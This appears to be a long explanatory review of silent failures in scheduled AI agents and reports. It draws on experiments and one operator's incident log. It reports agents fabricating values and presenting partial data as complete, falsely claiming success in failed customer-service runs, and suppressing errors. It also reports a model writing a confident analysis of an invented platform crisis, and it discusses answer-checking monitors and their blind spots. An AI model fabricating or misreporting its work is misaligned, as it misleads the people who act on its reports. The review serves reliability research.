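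Even correct answers can have citations that don't support them. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, examined the summaries Google shows above its search results, using 1,609 factual questions with known answers. About 91 percent of the summaries had the right answer, but only 39 percent were right and also had every claim supported by the cited passages. The second figure is probably too low, because Webb compared the claims only with the passages the links pointed to, and Google's model may have used other parts of the same pages. AI models did the judging, with a person checking a small sample, and Oumi sells tools for this kind of verification. Google objected that the question set contained errors and did not resemble real searches. These objections don't remove the problem that a reader can follow a link and not find the claim.

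More searching does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Onweller and colleagues let two leading models make 150 tool calls instead of 2, the accuracy of the cited facts fell by about 42 percent on average. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding needs some caution.

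Few readers check the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets in which 4 percent of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources. People who get a price email every weekday may be more careful when they are about to spend money based on its figures, but that isn't a safe assumption.

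### Several sites with one origin

Comparing the figure with other sites may not reveal that it is outdated, because those sites may have copied it from the same source. Suppose the agent finds the metal price of 2,310 on the mirror, on a trade news site and on a distributor's blog. If the news site and the blog both took the number from last month's official release, the agent has found the same outdated figure three times, yet the report says that several sources confirm the price.

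*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for how much such sources are worth. It assumes that the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and that the errors of any two sources have the correlation ρ. Then *k* sources are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five sources with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) count as five. If ρ is 0.8, they count as about 1.2, and no number of additional sources can bring the total above 1.25. Sites that copy a number exactly share its error exactly, so ρ is 1 and all of them together count as one. Treating every group of related sources as a single source can go too far, however. Two reporters who read the same release separately may each make their own mistakes, and comparing them can reveal a misprint.

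In practice ρ is unknown, and the agent has to work out which sources copied which. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested ways to keep AI judges from counting copied news reports as separate sources. Software that compares wording never detected a copy that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether a report added any new names or quotations worked better. It reduced the share of reworded false stories that a judge accepted from 67 percent to between 14 and 41 percent, depending on the setup. But this check recognized only 17 percent of ordinary articles that derived from the same source, and inventing a few details can weaken it. The paper recommends looking for errors that several articles share and for evidence outside the text, such as news agency credits, ownership and publication times. Removing copies does not help much if the judge accepts a story on the basis of a single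 report, as Gemini Flash, one of the models, did.

A model is likely to accept last month's price from the purchasing team's mirror because it is a very plausible value for this month's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already treated as plausible. The same experiments showed that a statement's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms the claim. A line on the mirror crediting the statistics office could therefore make the model more likely to accept the old price.

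Before treating the three pages as confirmation, the agent would have to trace each number to its origin and check which month it describes. It would also have to store the origin and month with the price, because a later run that receives only "2,310, confirmed by three sources" cannot detect that the three pages had one original source.

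## Incomplete data reported as complete

An agent can load the current version of the right page and still receive only part of its data. Suppose one of the purchasing team's suppliers lists 40 grades of steel, cheapest first, and the report gives their average price. The 20 cheaper grades average 600 dollars a tonne and the 20 more expensive ones average 800, so the true average is 700. One Monday, only the first 20 rows arrive. The agent averages them correctly and reports 600. On Tuesday the whole list arrives, and the agent reports a rise of 17 percent, although no price has changed.

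In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent that reported $32,000 in revenue instead of $48,750 had also treated incomplete data as complete, in this case half a table. The researchers measured how often agents make this error, compared it with other kinds of failure, and tested several remedies.

### A test with faults added on purpose

The agents worked in a small but real computer environment with files, databases, a command line and a local web server that returned prepared responses. Kaynar and colleagues wrote 30 tasks with known answers, which required a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. Every task had a second route to the answer, so an agent that could not read one file might find the data elsewhere.

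In each faulted run, the test software interfered with one chosen tool call. Some faults were temporary, and repeating the call worked half the time. Others, including partial data, recurred on every attempt.

The four agents ran on Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted every task three times under each applicable fault, for a total of 525 faulted runs per model and 2,100 in all. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the known answers and classified them as correct answers, honest failures or fabrications. Two other models graded a sample of 216 runs by the same method and agreed on 94 percent.

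DeepSeek fabricated an answer in 5.5 percent of its faulted runs, the larger Llama in 18.7 percent, Claude Haiku in 19.0 percent and the smaller Llama in 25.9 percent. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9 against 67.6 percent) but fabricated more than three times as often. A model's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when it fails.

### Partial data and refusals

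The kind of fault also made a large difference. The table combines the results of all four models.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
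| Program ended with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or page not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to the most fabrication in every model, including DeepSeek, where the rate was 27.2 percent. Denied permissions were much harder to work around, but agents usually admitted that they had failed.

The 38.3 percent fabrication rate is probably too low for agents that received damaged data. It covers 324 runs, but in 17 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all 124 fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate would be 56 percent. In web responses, the fault apparently rescaled numbers instead of removing rows.

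Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does. In their data, the kind of fault explains 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model explains 3.8 percent. But about nine-tenths of the variation has other causes, such as differences between tasks or chance.

### Changing only the returned content

The faults in the table differ in several ways, including which tools they affect and whether they disappear on a second attempt. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which the fault always affected the same call in the same way and only the returned content varied. They tested each kind of content in 324 runs, covering 27 tasks and four models with three repetitions.

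Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with a valid but empty result, and 16.0 percent with a message that the data were unavailable. Only the content they received changed, so it must account for the difference. The effect appeared in every model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with the message. For the smaller Llama, the weakest model, the rates were 37 and 33 percent, so the message hardly helped.

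Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents report incomplete data as complete because they accept plausible data as valid when they first see it and build the answer on it. Part of a table can look like valid data, unlike a message denying access. Consistent with this, agents rarely went back to check. In 91 percent of the 609 runs where partial or garbled data arrived, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

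The experiment with varied content is better evidence than retry counts against the rival explanation that agents invent an answer after many failed attempts, when they are running out of steps. Kaynar and colleagues point out that agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it once or not at all. But partial data never fail visibly, so all runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. Agents that met a denied permission or a login fabricated in 11 to 15 percent of runs, however often they retried.

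Truncated responses caused very few fabrications in Sethi and colleagues' test, which seems to contradict Kaynar and colleagues' results. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the truncation removed the single value that the user had asked for, and the model could detect that it was missing. Truncation is most dangerous when the remaining data still produce an answer, as in Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, where the remaining rows were enough to calculate a total.

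### Noticing the problem and reporting it

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can include a note that a table seems to be missing rows. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, and the rate with partial data rose from 38 to 52 percent. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the extra fabrications replaced answers that would have admitted failure.

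An agent can also notice a problem and pass the result on anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which 14 models received corrupted results from web searches, other models and programs that run code. On average, they adopted the corrupted search results 68 percent of the time. The models sometimes questioned a result or even stated the right answer in their written reasoning, but they rarely warned the user.

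Kaynar and colleagues tested a simple remedy, a short instruction telling the agent to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall, with almost no loss of correct answers. It fell most where the agent got an explicit error, for example from 15 to 6 percent after a denied permission. With partial data it didn't fall (38 percent before, 40 percent after). The instruction doesn't clearly rule out averaging 20 of 40 steel prices, because every number the agent used came from a tool.

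Sethi and colleagues got a larger effect by making the model state, on a separate line before its answer, whether retrieval had succeeded. Fabrications and false excuses together fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. But every response in their test was unusable, and usually visibly so. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table would probably report success. The purchasing team would do better to have the agent state how many rows of the steel list it received and how many it expected.

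### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agent. An early version simply asked the monitor whether the final answer was fabricated. It made 118 rejections, of which 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones, because the monitor had no way to know the right answer. The final version relies mostly on ordinary program code and makes four checks:

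1. The program picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in everything the tools returned. If it finds none of them, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor tells the agent to restate its result with one.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation with the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the results differ. It does this before any rejection under the first check, because a correct total often appears in no tool output.
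4. A language model judges whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection, the agent gets an instruction and one chance to revise its answer, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a good result. The monitor can also intervene earlier, up to five times per run, but only after a tool has returned an error.

With the monitor, the fabrication rate fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and the share of correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. The program code alone reduced fabrication to 13.4 percent. Claude Haiku fabricated less often with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the monitor's mistakes occurred because its recalculation was based on a misreading of the task, which led it to reject correct totals.

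The first check is too lenient for a price report. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool outputs, so an email with one real price and nine invented ones would pass. A purchasing team would need to check every price separately.

With partial data, the monitor lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The program code without the language model didn't lower it, and the rate was 40.7 percent. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs because no error had appeared.

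### Why a total can match its inputs and still be wrong

Starting the monitor earlier would not have solved the problem. The recalculation adds up the rows that the agent received, so it also gets 32,000 dollars. The missing 16,750 dollars are in rows that never arrived. Checks that use only the retrieved rows, including those run by software that validates the work of data-analysis agents, can show that the arithmetic is right but not that the data are complete.

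Detecting the gap takes information from outside those rows. The supplier's page might state that it lists 40 grades, or the agent might have a record that yesterday's list had 40 rows. Sometimes the agent can ask the source a second question. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, used this approach to test APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. If N is the number of records that match a condition, then for any two yes-or-no conditions A and B

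N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a supplier sells 120 copper products, of which 45 are in stock and 75 are not. The in-stock and out-of-stock counts should add up to the total. If the service instead returns its page limit of 20 for all three counts, at least one must be wrong, because 20 + 20 is not 20. If the supplier's database has lost half of its products, this check won't detect the loss, because the three smaller counts will still add up.

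### What agents do after a warning

Dip and colleagues then tested what happens when the agent learns that a count has failed this check. The agents had to count matching records in a catalog of 400, and a hidden fault made the service return wrong counts with a success code. The table gives the share of faulted runs that ended with a wrong count. The first row is the average for seven open models, and the other rows are for OpenAI models from 2026.

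| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission to answer "unknown" | Failed count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

A warning that the data was incomplete stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from giving the count in most runs, but it made little difference to the other models' answers. The open models' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43 with the warning, yet they usually gave the count anyway. Allowing models to answer "unknown" helped, though not reliably, and only withholding the count worked for every model.

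Withholding doesn't recover the right number. The open models' share of correct answers in faulted runs fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent, and in nearly all the other runs they stated that the count could not be determined. In an email nobody reviews, avoiding wrong counts is worth losing some correct ones. The method also depends on a check that detects the fault. On six new kinds of fault, some of them invisible to the check, wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent.

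Kaynar and colleagues' experiment used small or old models, so these results are useful as evidence about newer ones. The GPT-5.6 models are newer, though OpenAI has since released others, and without a check they were wrong in most faulted runs. They also made such errors with real services. When Dip and colleagues gave them documentation with one wrong filter name for nine public research APIs, the models reported a wrong count in 57.8 percent of runs on average. Most of the wrong counts included too much data, however, so they don't show how often newer models would accept half a table.

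### How often data arrive incomplete

All the rates in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment apply to runs in which the researchers had set up a fault. The risk for a real report would be the relevant rate multiplied by the share of runs that encounter such a fault. If one run in a hundred received partial data and 38.3 percent of those ended in fabrication, the purchasing team's 260 runs a year would produce about one wrong report from this cause. If one run in ten received partial data, they would produce about ten. The true share is unknown, and the experiment can't measure it because it used prepared web responses.

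When Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than they allow, six returned fewer records than requested, with a success code and no error message. A file format's size limit can also drop records without warning. In 2020, England's health authorities discovered that truncated files had left thousands of coronavirus cases out of the daily counts.

The software around the model can also discard data that arrived intact. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines an agent that diagnoses computer faults. The agent's software cut every tool result at a fixed length, which removed the end of 3,827 of 11,189 results before they reached the model. Because the fields always came in the same order, the cut kept removing the same ones. In one set of cut results, a list near the start reached the model 99.3 percent of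 the time and a later list 4.7 percent. The model had plenty of room for the missing text, since the longest prompt used less than 6 percent of what it could take in. Two of seven widely available agent toolkits cut long results in a similar way, one by keeping only the first 500 characters and the other by removing the middle.

Such cuts do not always produce wrong answers. When Sehgal and colleagues reintroduced the cut in a controlled test, the agent still identified the faulty process in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut. It found the name in other results but needed more tool calls (a median of 68 instead of 53). In a larger case, where the cut deleted the main evidence and the agent had no obvious other way to find it, the agent failed in all five runs with the cut and in three of six without it. A price that appears only once on a long page resembles the larger case,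 because a cut could remove its only mention.

Sometimes a query returns no data, and the agent concludes that none exists. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a commercial service that lists people by job. A search for "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" found none, and the service returned a success code without indicating that it didn't recognize the term.

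Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to such searches. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agents tried another term only 11 times and never found the records. In 41 percent of the runs they told the user that no such people existed, and in 12 percent they invented a figure. Most answers included some caution. Similar tests with two other companies' services produced no false empty results. If a supplier's site uses the spelling "aluminum", though, a search for "aluminium" might find nothing, and the purchasing team could read in its report that the supplier no longer sells the metal.

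## Eight weeks of silent errors in one scheduled assistant

To learn which faults arise in everyday use and how long they go unnoticed, someone has to run a scheduled assistant for weeks and investigate every failure, because experiments with planted faults can't show either.

*Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on a Mac Mini desktop computer and had 36 scheduled jobs in early May 2026. The jobs include digests of new research papers, a nightly analysis of stored notes and a weekly review. The assistant sends the results to its user over WhatsApp.

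Over eight weeks from April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed without a usable warning reaching a person. By the end, the assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs and used models from eight providers. It also had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 checks of its settings and running state, which passed during most of the incidents.

### How Wu selected the incidents

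Wu counted an incident if something was broken for a time while the system's own indicators showed no problem. The count also includes some cases where an alert arrived but gave no useful cause. Wu accepts that others might classify two or three incidents differently.

This rule excludes every fault that a test caught, because those faults were never silent. The record also omits any error that nobody had discovered by the end of the eight weeks. The 22 incidents therefore don't show what share of the assistant's runs went wrong.

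Wu worked with Claude to build the system, analyze and classify the incidents, and draft the account of the results. No outsider repeated the classification, and Wu reconstructed two early incidents after the fact. The code and all 22 analyses are public, so other people can check the dates and counts. It is unclear how long the system has been running. In a post from early April, Wu wrote of 12 months in production, but the later account dates continuous operation from March 2026.

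### Five kinds of cause

Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by their mechanism.

Some errors came from the computer or its operating system. One of them stopped the assistant's watchdog, a program that checks whether the other programs are still working. The watchdog stayed off for seven days because nothing was checking it. Other scheduled software has similar problems. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (2026) describes a job that was supposed to mark each show on a website as live once it started. The job ran every 60 seconds, but the production system lacked time zone data, so the job skipped every show and logged no error.

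Other incidents came from a wrong assumption in the design. One program relied on the model writing a fixed number of lines for every item. When the model left out a line, all the later fields shifted by one, and users received messages with a separator mark in place of the title. Tests written with the same assumption can miss such an error. In another incident, 12 tests passed because their sample text had headings in a format that the real program never produced.

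In another class of errors, the software lost the error message or its useful part. The evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because other jobs had used up the backup model provider's free allowance. The provider's reply included this, but three programs in turn each passed on less of it, and the alert that reached Wu gave no cause.

Lost errors may become more common as AI writes more software. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that the coding agents it tested in late 2025 repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user. In the assistant's own scripts, Wu found 51 commands that sent a message and discarded any resulting error.

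Four incidents involved fabrication. In one, the evening digest's input included a list of that day's most relevant papers as background. The model inferred that Wu's own project had shipped, and the digest reported a public release with an invented source label. The version number came from the project's internal list of changes and appeared nowhere else.

The largest class, with eight incidents, covers steps that nobody carried out and diagnostic tools that gave misleading results. It also includes a file-naming mistake, in which the agent finished a task and saved a note about it as HEARTBEAT.md. The software around the agent reserves that file. If it contains any text, the model must answer with a fixed code word whenever nothing needs attention, and another program deletes the code word from outgoing messages. As a result, the user got no reply to any message for 13 hours.

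According to Wu, only fabrication by a model has no precedent in older software. A forgotten step or a lost error message can disable any automated report.

### How a malformed character became an industry crisis

Every night, a job that Wu calls "dream" looks for patterns in about 290 notes. In its first step, a model extracts short "signals" from the notes, and the job stores them. In the second, a model reads the stored signals and writes an analysis that connects them. One night, the job went wrong as follows:

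1. Some text copied from the web contained a malformed character. It was a surrogate, a code that has no meaning on its own because it represents one half of a character.
2. The program that was writing the request to the model stopped with an error at this character, which left the request incomplete.
3. The incomplete request went out anyway. The software that forwards requests to the models rejected it with status code 400, which means that the request is invalid.
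4. The job logged the rejection. Programs of this kind have one output channel for results and another for error messages, and the logging function used the channel for results.
5. The next part of the job read that channel and stored what it found. The store of signals filled up with the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The second model received these messages with an instruction to look for signals that connected different fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
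7. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) describes a real attack on the company, but it took place in July, after Wu's eight weeks, and is unrelated. According to Wu, trouble at a platform was the most likely story to fit a batch of error codes. This doesn't explain why the model named Hugging Face, but one of the assistant's other jobs apparently collects papers from there, so the name may have been in the notes.

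Wu divides nearly every incident into a trigger, a flaw that spread the problem and a gap that hid it. Here the trigger was the malformed character. The flaw was in the logging function, which put error messages where data should have gone. The gap was that no later step checked whether a stored signal was really a signal. The job therefore finished normally, and the user saw polished text with no sign of a failed request.

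The most important repair was adding ">&2", which sent the log messages to the error channel. Removing malformed characters would have fixed only the trigger, and a request that failed for another reason, such as an expired password, could have ended up in a digest in the same way.

In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini never fabricated an answer when the tool's response carried an error status. The model that wrote about Hugging Face received no error status, only the text of an error message where the findings should have been. The purchasing team's workflow could have the same flaw. If a script stores whatever a supplier's server returns, and a later step takes the first number as the price, a reply of "503 Service Unavailable" becomes a price of 503 dollars.

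Alerts can also reach a model through its chat history. The assistant's software once saved an alert from the watchdog there as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac. Weeks later, Wu found that the setting was relevant to a different fault, but the model had no evidence for its advice when it gave it.

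### A job that never ran and a review that marked itself successful

In April, Wu finished a new daily analysis. The code worked, the tests passed, and the job was on the assistant's list of active jobs. But nobody added it to the operating system's separate schedule, which had to be done by hand. Wu reports that the job missed two runs at 22:30 and that the user noticed after 48 hours.

Two programs could have revealed the omission earlier, but both had small bugs. One searched for only one of two possible warnings. The other, a tool for editing the timetable, could report success even when the system had rejected the change. The logs didn't show the omission either, because a job that never starts writes no logs.

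A job on the timetable can also deliver at the wrong time or not at all. In early April, just before the period of the 22 incidents, a digest due at 8 a.m. arrived at 4 a.m. The job list had the new times, but the operating system was still running the job every three hours. The checks had confirmed that the job was on the timetable but hadn't compared the times. A day later, Wu traced three days of missing notifications to timetable entries that didn't load the assistant's settings (*When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself*). Without those settings, the software used a placeholder instead of the user's phone number. All 692 tests that existed at the time had passed.

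The weekly review arrived, but its content was wrong. When its request to a model failed, the job switched to a simple program that picks lines out of the notes, and this program output leftover section headings as the review. The job still recorded in its status file that a model had written the text, because it recorded this after every run. The result looked plausible enough to pass a casual reading for weeks. No model invented anything here, so instructing the model not to fabricate would have made no difference.

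Models also make false reports of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service with models from eight families. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent ended 45 to 48 percent of failed runs by claiming success, although the records showed the action had not taken place. In the telecom tasks, this happened in only 3 percent of failed runs. The risk evidently depends a lot on the kind of work, so the frequencies in Wu's record may not hold for another assistant.

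### How long the errors lasted

The table lists seven of the incidents with their duration.

| Incident | Duration | What hid the error or its cause |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's central service was down | 9 hours | Three separate alarms failed |
| The user got no replies | 13 hours | The software deleted the code word as designed |
| The new daily analysis did not run | 2 days | A job that never starts leaves no log |
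| The evening digest failed | 2 days | The alert gave no cause |
| The watchdog was off | 7 days | Nothing checked the watchdog |
| The weekly review contained leftover headings | Weeks | The status file recorded a successful model call |
| Backups to an external disk failed | 60 days | The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools |

Wu gives the range as 13 hours to 60 days, which leaves out the nine-hour outage. Some of these durations also include time spent finding the cause after the failure was detected. Wu knew that the digest was failing but needed two days to find out why. The backup fault was under investigation for weeks before Wu found the cause, so its detection delay was less than 60 days.

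The delays are long for a report that people act on. At five emails a week, an error that lasts seven days affects five of the purchasing team's reports, and one that lasts 60 days affects about 43.

Wu observed that mistakes in ordinary program code were usually found quickly, in a test or on the next run. The long-lived errors were in places where no test ran, such as operating system permissions, the programs that monitor other programs, and differences between the job list and the timetable. The pattern makes sense, but it rests on 22 cases, and the longest-lived errors may be missing because nobody has found them yet.

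The backup fault lasted so long because macOS blocked both the backup and the tools that Wu ran to diagnose it. By default, macOS doesn't let scheduled programs read certain parts of the disk. The tools returned nothing, and the software recorded this as a normal result. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including a faulty connection and the format of the disk, before the system's security log showed the refusals. The tools now record when the system has denied them access.

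Agents make the same mistake with empty results. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to switch to a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without any output, and the agent continued as if it had worked. It built a website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23. In a scheduled report, an empty result can also look like a quiet day. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a service that searches every day for items relevant to academics. One Sunday the system failed and logged nothing. It scored a couple of dozen items and found none relevant, which looked like a week without good matches.

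### Who noticed

Wu estimates that a person using the assistant discovered about 70 percent of the 22 incidents (15 or 16). Typical complaints were that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, but the selection rule guarantees that result.

The 70 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for a report with ordinary readers. Wu concedes that this operator may be unusually attentive, and in at least one case the reader had also built the system. Wu writes that "a user" noticed the digest that came at 4 a.m., but also that the message woke Wu up. Someone who had set the delivery time would know at once that it was wrong.

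The complaints were also mostly about things a reader can see without checking facts, such as a missing message or thin content. The purchasing team would need an invoice or the supplier's page to notice that a price was listed as 495 dollars instead of 412.50.

Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's messages as a user would. A language model now also reviews each day's output. It has found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it once wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

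### What the checks could have prevented

Partway through the eight weeks, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place before each one could have caught it. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they could have given a partial early warning in two cases. In 12 cases, the checks missed the fault because nobody had thought to test that aspect of the system.

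Wu also asked whether the checks added afterwards would stop the same kind of fault from happening again. The answer was yes, at least in part, for 13 of the 15.

The zero is not very surprising, because a fault that a check caught in time would not have become a silent incident and would not be among the 15. Even if the checks had stopped a hundred other faults in those weeks, the result would still be zero, so the audit can't measure how useful they were overall. It does show that the 827 checks, or however many existed at the time, missed at least 15 faults that somebody noticed only later.

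The figure of 13 of 15 needs caution for a different reason. The people who wrote the new checks (with Claude's help) made that judgment themselves, about faults they already understood. Wu has stronger evidence about recurrence. Fixing one bug often didn't prevent another of the same kind. Two days after Wu corrected a script that lacked a line for loading a software module, an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight other scripts. When Wu wrote a program to scan all the code for a type of fault, that type did not recur, though the eight weeks left little time for it to.

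### Keeping errors out of the report

The most direct defense separates errors from data. All of the assistant's scripts must now send log messages to the error channel, and a scanner looks for scripts that don't. The software also marks alerts and removes them from the chat history before the model reads it. These rules work whatever the error is about because they don't depend on identifying suspicious messages.

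Source labels are meant to stop the model from misreading correct information, as it did when it announced the release. Every text in a prompt now has one of five credibility labels, and the model has to mark each claim that connects different fields as strongly or weakly supported. Wu also added instructions against fabrication, some of which ban exact phrases from earlier incidents. In the nightly analysis, the targeted patterns, such as long chains of cause and effect, became 53 to 92 percent less frequent. This figure measures wording and would miss a false claim without the word "therefore", so it doesn't show that the analyses became more accurate by the same amount.

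To catch jobs that never run, the software compares the job list with the operating system's timetable. This check would have found the unscheduled analysis, but not the notifications to the placeholder number, because those jobs were on the timetable. Wu reports that in the first week the check found 36 planned and 36 actual jobs, with no false alarms. Other comparisons did find gaps. For example, the assistant's settings listed seven model providers, but only two were available because the other five lacked access keys.

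Wu has published these tools for other projects. The download page for *openclaw-ontology-engine* on PyPI, a public catalog of Python software, lists a scanner for log messages in the results channel and a comparison of planned with actual jobs. Users have to write the rules for their own systems.

The nine-hour outage showed why an alert must not depend on the system whose failure it reports. One alarm stayed silent because a filter for quiet hours blocked both message channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program noticed the problem but only wrote a warning in a log. A third restarted the service and reported success without checking that the restart had worked. An alert that the central service is down now goes by a route that doesn't use that service. The watchdog also updates a small file regularly, and a separate job checks the file's age.

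A company that emails a scheduled report could do something similar by having a separate program on another machine send a warning if no report has arrived by 7:15. This would catch a run that never started, but not a wrong figure in a report that arrived on time.

Some of the defenses caused new incidents. Wu had extended the comparison of job lists to also add missing jobs to the timetable, but the two lists wrote a job's name differently, so it added a duplicate entry on three occasions. The comparison now only reports differences. A new helper for retrying failed commands silently stopped twenty scripts partway through. In response, Wu made a rule that the developer should try to remove an equivalent safeguard before adding a new one.

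### Testing whether the checks work

A check that never raises an alarm may be broken. The assistant had 67 checks that did nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field of a file, so it ran an empty instruction 67 times and recorded 67 passes. In another case, a summary counted the checks that had failed but not those that had crashed, and it reported that all the rules held.

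Wu found the 67 empty checks after deliberately breaking one new rule and getting no alarm. Every new check now has to pass this kind of test: Wu introduces the fault that the check is supposed to catch, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then removes the fault. The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and always found it, because the phrase was in the check itself.

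The purchasing team could test its own workflow in the same way. It could save a copy of a supplier's page, delete the price, run the report on the copy and email the result only to the tester. If the report still contains a price for that supplier, the check has failed. A second copy could have an error message in place of the price, and a third could have yesterday's date.

Wu later ran a larger test with 16 deliberate faults. The checks did not catch all of them on the first attempt, but they did after Wu added more checks. Ten of the faults repeated known incidents, and the other six targeted weaknesses that Wu already suspected. In the audit, most of the misses had come from faults that nobody had thought of.

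## Misinformation carried from one run to the next

Most of the errors in Wu's assistant lasted because the underlying fault remained and affected successive runs. A wrong figure can also persist after its cause is gone, because later runs use notes and reports from earlier ones. Runs may also share a conversation history, so each new run starts with the text of earlier ones in the model's context.

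### How one wrong baseline spoils two reports

Suppose a material costs 412.50 dollars before tax from Friday to Tuesday. On Monday the purchasing team's agent picks up the taxed price of 495 dollars and reports a rise of 20 percent. On Tuesday it picks up the correct pre-tax price, compares it with Monday's 495 and reports a fall of 16.7 percent. Checking Tuesday's price against the supplier's page won't reveal the mistake, which is in Monday's price. Any five-day average in the report will also be 4 percent too high, at 429 dollars, in all five reports that include Monday.

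The agent may also save an explanation of the price change, such as a note that this supplier's prices are volatile. That note can remain after the two prices have dropped out of the report.

*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked deliberate errors through the memory of an assistant running on a mid-sized open model. At the end of the conversation, 80 percent of the altered values were still in memory. They raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the model had to look for the fault without being told that its answer was wrong, it reported no fault in two-thirds of these cases. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the record seemed to support the answer.

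It therefore matters where the team makes a correction. In the experiments in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing the stored memory reduced the error's effect more than repairing only the follow-up questions that the error had influenced. Repairing both removed nearly all of the effect.

### Many notes from one source

An agent that saves a summary after every run can end up with many notes that repeat one claim. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a later correction. They stored an outdated or wrong answer to each of 190 questions in four memory systems, and tested three versions of each system. In the first, the system only stored the answer once. In the second, the agent also looked it up six times without saving anything. In the third, the agent saved a new note after each of the six lookups. Every version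 then received the same verified correction. The agent did 30 more lookups without saving anything, and then was asked the original question.

When DeepSeek V4 Flash was the answering model, it never gave the old answer in the two versions without extra notes, and its accuracy was 98 percent. With the six extra notes, it gave the old answer in 20–23 percent of cases, depending on the memory system, and its accuracy fell to 64–68 percent.

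The notes had this effect because a memory search returns only a few results. The researchers calculated how much of the list the old claim occupied as

ED = Σ *wᵣbᵣsᵣ* / Σ *wᵣ*, where *wᵣ* = 1 / log₂(*r* + 1).

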